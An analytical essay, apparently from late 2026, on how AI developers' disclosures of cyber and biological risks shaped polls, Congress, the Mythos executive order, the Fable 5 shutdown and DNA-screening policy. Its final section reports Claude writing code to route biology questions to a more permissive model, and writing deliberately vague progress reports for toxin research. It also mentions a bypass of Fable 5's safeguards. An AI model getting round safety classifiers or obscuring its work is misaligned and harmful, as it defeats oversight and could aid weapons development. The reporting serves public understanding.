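It is also unclear how many people the post persuaded. Within about a week, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported that a majority feared extinction. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll to show that most Americans believed the industry's warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac reported at the end of the month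 that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The wording changed from poll to poll, so these numbers are hard to compare with the much lower ones from earlier in the year. In a March survey by YouGov, 41% were concerned that some kind of technology would end the human race. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported an even lower figure from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June.

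| Poll | When | Question, in brief | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Common Dreams | September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

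Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% can be concerned about it and still say it isn't likely. The difference between 27% and 73% could therefore come largely from the questions. Quinnipiac did not report the survival question in March, and its one comparable result, on harm in daily life, hadn't risen. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, does describe a recent increase in concern. It also found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Coxon's post may well have raised concern about extinction in particular, but there is little evidence of a lasting change.

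Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't guarantee political pressure either. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but still ranked other issues higher. A politician who read the poll would have had little reason to expect AI to decide many votes.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

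Some researchers who work on bias, surveillance or job losses worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, then measured their concerns.

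In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in every group. This is good evidence that an alarming message can change beliefs, at least briefly. But the experiments tested headlines, and a company's finding that it "cannot rule out" a danger may have a weaker effect.

The polls fit this result. In Quinnipiac's September survey, after weeks of news about rogue AI, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Annenberg asked about thirteen subjects in 2026, and people were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. The only attitude in its survey that hardened between spring and summer was opposition to data centres, a local and immediate concern.

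Even if voters can worry about many issues at once, distraction could still be a problem in Congress. Committees have limited time for hearings, so a hearing on superintelligence may replace one on chatbots and children.

### What catches a legislator's attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran the most relevant experiment on lawmakers, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information about AI policy, some told a story, and the control emails only described the think tank. They then recorded which offices clicked on links to further material or signed up for a webinar and attended it.

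Emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. One story, according to The Living Library, was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Legislators responded equally to emails about ethics and about economic competition. Engagement rose most in states with little previous experience of AI policy and in more professional legislatures, which tend to have more staff to read emails.

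The result is encouraging for technical disclosure because it shows that dry information can attract attention even on a complex subject. But a click doesn't show that a legislator changed their mind. The emails also came from a think tank in late 2021, before ChatGPT, when legislators received much less email about AI.

*Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments, conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, that tracked legislators' public positions on bills. Policy information from the lobbyists had no detectable effect on those positions, but the same information did have an effect when a member of the legislature's own staff provided it. If this holds for AI, a company's report on its own model may do little to move legislators directly, because the company has an obvious interest in what they decide. The report's findings might have more effect if they came from congressional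 staff or a government testing body such as CAISI.

Personal stories may also help a message get noticed. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials, each with thousands of emails to federal and state policymakers about drug addiction and recovery. The recipients had already shown an interest in the subject, so the trials provide little evidence about how to reach a legislator who has never thought about it. The results fit the contrast between Coxon's post and the Risk Report, but Schiff and Schiff found no clear advantage for stories when the subject was AI.

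### From a spying report to calls for a ban

Congress reacted quickly to one detailed company disclosure, Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Chinese spying campaign. Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, though the hackers got into only a few of them. Senator Chris Murphy demanded that Congress make AI regulation a national priority, which provoked LeCun's charge that the industry was manipulating Murphy. Within two weeks the House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify. On 17 December its members questioned Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for dangerous capabilities, at a hearing that also covered quantum computing and cloud security.

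Anthropic's report was probably easier to act on because it gave the committee a new example of Chinese hacking, a threat it already dealt with, and because it described a real attack with victims and a culprit. Holding a hearing shows that members paid attention, but it doesn't show that their beliefs about regulation changed.

Coxon's warning reached a larger audience but drew a less focused response. According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar called the situation an emergency and demanded hearings and a ban on superintelligence; Sanders promised a bill to enact the ban and pause AI development. The two had announced their plan the week before Coxon resigned. Representative Lori Trahan pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee advanced models, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. Coxon gave these Democrats and Sanders, an independent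 who votes with them, a new argument for measures they already supported.

Republican reactions varied more. The Next Web reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". David Sacks, by then chair of the President's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's share sale paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and said the free market and cooperation between industry and government could reduce the danger. Sacks and Michael belonged to an administration already in conflict with Anthropic, so their responses may reflect that dispute as much as the warning.

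Critics faulted Congress for holding so few hearings on AI. The journalist Eric Michael Garcia complained of "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens national security, privacy and employment, which overlooks the one in December. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise wrote that the Senate committee responsible for commerce and technology, which Cruz chairs, had no hearings on AI scheduled for the next four months.

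## Did the Mythos disclosure cause the US government to act?

The executive branch moved much faster than Congress. In the eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the administration made testing agreements with three more developers and issued an order on reviewing models before release. The same administration had earlier revoked its predecessor's AI safety order, and the timing suggests that the announcement changed its approach. But officials might have done much the same without a public announcement, because Anthropic had briefed them before it published anything and OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks.

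### What Anthropic published and what it told officials

Anthropic trained Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, but it proved unusually good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

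Anthropic published technical details for only some of the flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime. Outsiders could check a few findings immediately but had to take most of them on trust. Some confirmation came from users. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) cites a report from Mozilla that its Firefox team had used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined.

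The company said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join after several weeks of collaboration with the US government and others.

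Officials heard about the model before the public did. A company official told the Miami Herald that before the limited release, Anthropic had briefed senior people across the government on the model's full capabilities, for both attack and defence. Those briefed included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. A source gave RTÉ a similar account. Neither described the briefings in detail, so we don't know how much officials learned beyond what Anthropic told the public in April.

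### Eight weeks from warning to order

About a week before the announcement, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with Dario Amodei and the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and two security companies. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says Vance and Bessent asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Vance had championed deregulation but became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

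On 7 April, the day Anthropic published its findings, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury to make sure they were preparing for Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, so Bessent and Powell could have arranged this one at short notice. Even so, given the timing, they were probably acting on what they had heard privately.

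Government agencies soon wanted to use Mythos. On 17 April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies hoped to get access. The Pentagon had made this harder in March by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk during their dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, was testing Mythos by 22 April.

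On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House might make developers prove that future models were safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Bailey recounts that Wiles had walked the idea back by that evening.

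Agencies also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials sympathetic to industry. During the dispute, CAISI's testing announcements disappeared from a government website.

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch the president sign an order on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks had telephoned President Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him of a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order.

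Twelve days later he signed a very similar order in private. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences from the May draft. The commerce secretary had gained a formal role, and the government could now get a model up to 30 days before other partners, instead of 90. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

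### What the order says

Most of Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) concerns the government's own defences. Agencies must strengthen their networks, hire more security specialists and set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws.

Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can attack computer systems, and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for sharing such models with the government.

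| Step | Who decides | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the benchmark and threshold | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with other agencies | No |
| Designate a model as covered | The NSA director, after consulting others | No |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Yes |
| Choose trusted partners for early access | The developer and the government together | Yes |

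Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that a developer can't see or contest the test used to label its model (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The objection is fair, though the NSA would presumably need a developer's help to test a model that isn't yet on sale.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners may have a model to themselves. The arrangement closely resembles Project Glasswing in giving chosen defenders a dangerous model first. The main difference is that the government now helps choose them.

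Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. According to Just Security, the president couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without support from an existing or new statute. The White House stressed the order's limits, saying "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

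### How officials have carried it out

The government began to intervene in releases before it had a framework. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and at first gave about 20 customers access, but said it did not want this to become the long-term default. According to teiss, Sam Altman, its chief executive, thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers".

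Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and briefed companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was expected to include rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property for the models developers share. Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. If it did, it may have changed less than the secrecy suggests.

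The administration had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews while agencies implement the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's disclosure may therefore have helped lead the government to test more models but tell the public less about the results.

OpenAI used the voluntary process before it released GPT-6 Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed the model and said of the process, "But we of course did it." Outsiders have only the companies' descriptions, so they can't tell what the review examined or whether it changed anything.

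In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. A month later the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge which models meet it. The paper proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because they have the expertise and secure facilities to do so and don't depend on developers' money.

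Trump took a further voluntary step on 29 September, when he and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. Under one clause, models should not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the clause followed disclosures of such incidents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

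### Would officials have acted anyway?

The administration's earlier hostility to AI safety efforts is good evidence that something changed its mind. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up an atmosphere of fear. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute that June, he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". By May 2026 his department was recruiting companies to have their models tested by the renamed institute.

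People inside the administration's circle also named Mythos as the cause. Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April, announced that he had created a cyber weapon and "spiked the cortisol level". He conceded there was "some truth to it" (The Journal, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Sacks had a motive to exaggerate, because he disliked the new scrutiny and wanted to blame Anthropic for it. But his account fits both the dates and the text of the order. The testing in Section 3 covers only cyber abilities, although developers had been publishing warnings about biological ones for a year.

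The best counterevidence comes from a source who told Axios that one security framework was in the works before Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes it as a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models that federal, state and local governments use. This shows that some officials were worried about AI security before April, but the plan is a different policy from reviewing models before their public release, so it doesn't show that Executive Order 14409 was already on the way. CAISI had also kept testing models throughout Trump's term, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mythos seems to have sped up and widened work that a few offices were already doing.

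By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and OpenAI had been briefing federal agencies on a separate cyber model in April. If Anthropic had kept quiet, officials would probably have encountered the same abilities in a rival model within a month or two. They might have taken those abilities less seriously, because OpenAI didn't describe its model as too dangerous to sell. GPT-5.5 caused no separate panic when it appeared, but officials were already alarmed by then, so its reception isn't a reliable guide to how they would have reacted without Anthropic's disclosure.

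Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Their appeal came too late to explain the meetings in April or the agreements of 5 May. It may have helped the order survive Sacks's call, though the supporters got much less than they asked for.

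The cancellation shows that the disclosure had limited influence. Mythos is the most likely reason an order reached the president's desk, but one adviser was able to stop it on the day it was due to be signed, and the government's review period shrank by two thirds before Trump eventually signed an order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had described the cancelled version as about the mildest response a government could make to a serious risk.

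Just Security doubts that the administration changed course. It reads the order as typical of Trump's second term, in which the White House avoids ordinary rule-making and strikes deals with favoured companies. That would help to explain the order's form, but not why an administration that had ignored the subject for a year took it up in April.

### The publication, the briefings and the capability

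None of this would have happened if the model had been unable to find flaws. The NSA was trying it out within weeks, so officials would not have stayed worried for long if it had performed poorly. But a capability affects policy only after somebody tells policymakers about it or uses it in an attack.

The private briefings best explain the first reactions. Vance and Bessent made their call before the announcement, Vance had grown concerned after a briefing, and the bankers met at the Treasury on the day Anthropic published. These events would probably have happened even if Anthropic had told only the government.

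The publication could only have affected what came after it, and its effect is the hardest to isolate. It reached agencies and companies that had not been briefed, many of which then pressed for access. It also gave Bannon and other campaigners a concrete example. And it made inaction riskier for officials, because if a major attack had followed, the public would have known about the warning. These effects are plausible, but no official has said that the announcement persuaded them to act when the briefing had not. The ideal comparison would be a developer that briefed the government about a similar model and published nothing, but outsiders would have no way to know of such a case.

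Publishing may matter more when a company and its government are on bad terms. Bailey argues that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a security risk was one reason the administration was caught unprepared, because it made it harder for the company to give officials a clear picture of what was coming. Wiles met Amodei partly because the dispute was causing so many complaints inside the government. A public announcement at least reached every agency at once, including those that were avoiding the company.

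### The shutdown of Fable 5

In June Anthropic released two new models. Claude Mythos 5 went only to selected users, while Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had the same underlying abilities with more safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a partner in Project Glasswing, called administration officials to share a report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the shutdown to this call. Other technology executives also warned the government, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's claim that the administration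 asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a directive under export-control law, which normally restricts sales of sensitive technology to other countries. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality (Fortune, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

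Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Administration officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. A US official said the government had run its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

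Many security specialists sided with Anthropic, and some wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't share. He said that almost nobody in the industry thought the action had a factual basis. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the directive was out of proportion to the flaw, although they could not examine the government's tests.

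In the last full week of June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious use it found, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The same article mentions anonymously sourced reports that officials had feared a China-linked group might exploit the flaw.

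### Did Anthropic's warnings bring the directive on?

Yann LeCun blamed the government's action on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and added, "One reaps what one sows." Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes him alongside Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls for years but still called the directive a serious escalation by the government. LeCun's charge was easy to believe because only two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay that called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and used Mythos as its main example of the threat.

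The Mythos disclosure may have contributed to the government's decision to act. Anthropic told officials in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, then in June sold the public a product with the same abilities, restricted by safeguards. A gap in those safeguards was bound to alarm people who had believed the April warning. According to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but the government left it on sale.

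The administration gave a different reason. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Other officials described the controls as a last resort. These accounts come from people defending a disputed decision, but Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to withdraw the model is consistent with Anthropic's view that the flaw didn't justify withdrawing it.

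The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later also counts against LeCun's explanation. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. The government restricted it anyway because officials considered it about as capable as Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). So by late June, a company could face limits on a model without having warned about its dangers.

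However, the government treated the two companies differently. It made a request to OpenAI, which negotiated a staged release, but gave Anthropic a legal order with about 90 minutes' notice. Amodei's refusal or the company's long quarrel with the administration explains this difference better than Anthropic's warnings do, though Sacks denied that the dispute with the Pentagon played any part. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the government could use its new discretion against companies it was fighting with, and named Anthropic. Ten days later the government did act against Anthropic, but it used export controls, a power it already had.

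The warnings probably made officials quicker to believe the worst about Fable 5. But they were not enough to cause the directive, which also required Amazon's report, a failed negotiation and an administration willing to use a trade power on an AI model.

Staying silent about the model's dangers would not have prevented Amazon from finding the flaw or telephoning the White House, though other developers could wrongly conclude that it would have. Anthropic's candour about the safeguards did not help either. It had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry could be bypassed in some way, but nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass must be before a company should withdraw a model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of bypasses, to be developed with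 Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and promised the government access to future models before release. During the shutdown, Anthropic had also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

OpenAI's experience with Astra is more encouraging for disclosure. The company published its most severe cyber rating yet, let officials review the model and released it in September without a public confrontation. One case can't show that disclosure is safe for developers, particularly as OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. A more cautious company might tell officials everything and the public very little. The new framework allows this, because it protects what developers share with the government and doesn't require them to publish anything.

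## What have governments done about disclosed biological risks?

AI companies began warning the US government about biological weapons nearly three years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The government has responded more slowly than it did to Mythos, and most of its response doesn't concern AI models. For about a year, developers had to report the results of their biological tests to federal officials. Since that requirement ended, federal policy has focused on who can buy synthetic DNA.

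### The 2023 testimony and President Biden's order

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon depend on specialist knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that they could fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

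The senators had to take most of this on trust because Amodei gave no scores and described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail". He offered them private briefings and said that officials who had already been briefed found the results disquieting. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported alarm in both parties. Amodei wanted a law requiring every new model to pass safety tests before release, which he conceded might slow AI development substantially, but Congress didn't pass one.

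His forecast has held up better for experts than for beginners. By the summer of 2026, when the three years ended, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. But the Boston laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models.

President Biden's executive order came 14 weeks after the hearing. It required developers of the largest models to send the government their test results, including any on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This made compulsory something close to what Anthropic had just done voluntarily, but it was much less than Amodei had asked for, because models didn't have to pass the tests.

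The order also covered synthetic DNA, which laboratories can buy online. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. Screening matters for AI because someone who gets good advice from a model still needs the material. Biden told officials to write a screening framework and to make federal research money conditional on buying from suppliers that followed it.

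Anthropic's disclosure probably deserves only a little of the credit for the tighter DNA screening. The order gives AI as a reason for it but doesn't cite any company's findings. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk* notes that the health department had first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and that most commercial suppliers had already committed to screening through an industry consortium. Amodei pointed out that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March 2023. The briefings may have helped to draw officials' attention to AI, but the DNA policy was mostly an old idea that officials could now include in an AI order. The reporting duty looks more like a response to what companies had found.

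### What survived the revocation

The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced it. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (April 2024), which presented DNA screening as a way to manage the risks of AI, lasted slightly longer. In May 2025 Trump signed a separate order on biological research that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says this order overrode the existing requirements and left the future of screening uncertain. In its official notice, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR promised an update once the new framework was available.

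The 90 days ran out in August 2025 without a replacement. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that more than 400 days had passed since the order and asked whether a new framework existed. Three weeks later, Congress's researchers still couldn't determine whether one did, according to Legis1 (2026). They also found that no single federal law enforced biosafety and biosecurity beyond the Select Agent Program, which controls who can possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

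Trump signed the May 2025 order 17 days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so it can't have been a response to that year's company findings. The order mainly concerned gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. NTI's *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise* welcomed the section on DNA but warned that other parts threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

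### After the 2025 findings

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with a High rating for biological capability. The plan warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. It proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary attestation. It also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers and for CAISI to build tests for national security risks. The plan cited no company's test results, and officials must have written most of it before the ChatGPT agent finding. Still, it shows that an administration hostile to AI safety rules accepted that AI could help people make biological weapons.

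The replacement DNA policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, and new benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

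Scientists generally called the new US rules on synthetic DNA progress but found plenty of gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who worries that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy leaves out benchtop DNA synthesis machines already in use, and that scientists can alter a pathogen's DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

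The biggest gap is that privately funded laboratories can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would expand screening, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier. Major American DNA companies support legislation for the whole market, partly because firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense.

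AI companies' findings seem to have had little to do with either the policy or the bills. The policy carries out an order that predates the findings, and the complaint NTI cites from its preamble is about unfair competition between suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and biosecurity incidents. The company findings may have added to the concern about national security, but nobody has shown that they did. The paper also describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

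Government testing of models also started too early to be a response to the Opus 4 decision. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute had existed since 2023. When the Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI in June 2025, it listed biosecurity among the risks the institute would focus on, but didn't give the Opus 4 decision as a reason. If anything, Anthropic relied on the governments, using the two institutes' analysis for its judgement about chemical weapons. The public learns little from this testing. The 2024 agreements didn't provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

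### The September 2026 disclosure

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research.

| Research | Claude's part in it | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity | Edited research documents after refusing the grant application | Blocked the application |
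| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan studies and analyse data over several weeks | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it |
| An atlas of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Helped build both | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and wrote deliberately vague progress reports | Allowed most of it |

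The bird flu case is the most worrying if the research goes ahead. The virus has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently between humans. The researcher planned to introduce mutations linked to adaptation to mammals and airborne transmission, and the group probably had physical samples. Anthropic thinks Claude's contribution was mostly clerical, because the two models weren't capable of expert biology.

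In the chikungunya case, Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to a more permissive model. The developer had described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals. One of the developer's tests was written to fail if a prohibited question reached Claude.

In the last three cases, Claude did much of what the scientists wanted before Anthropic banned the accounts. "Disrupted", Anthropic's word for its response to all this activity, and "blocked", used in several headlines, both overstate what happened in those cases. The company had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new toxins that might also become painkillers. It concluded that it can't use classifiers to determine an expert's intentions, and that only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities.

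Anthropic thought the cases showed that state-linked scientists were routinely getting around its controls, but it didn't think they showed that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states had found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

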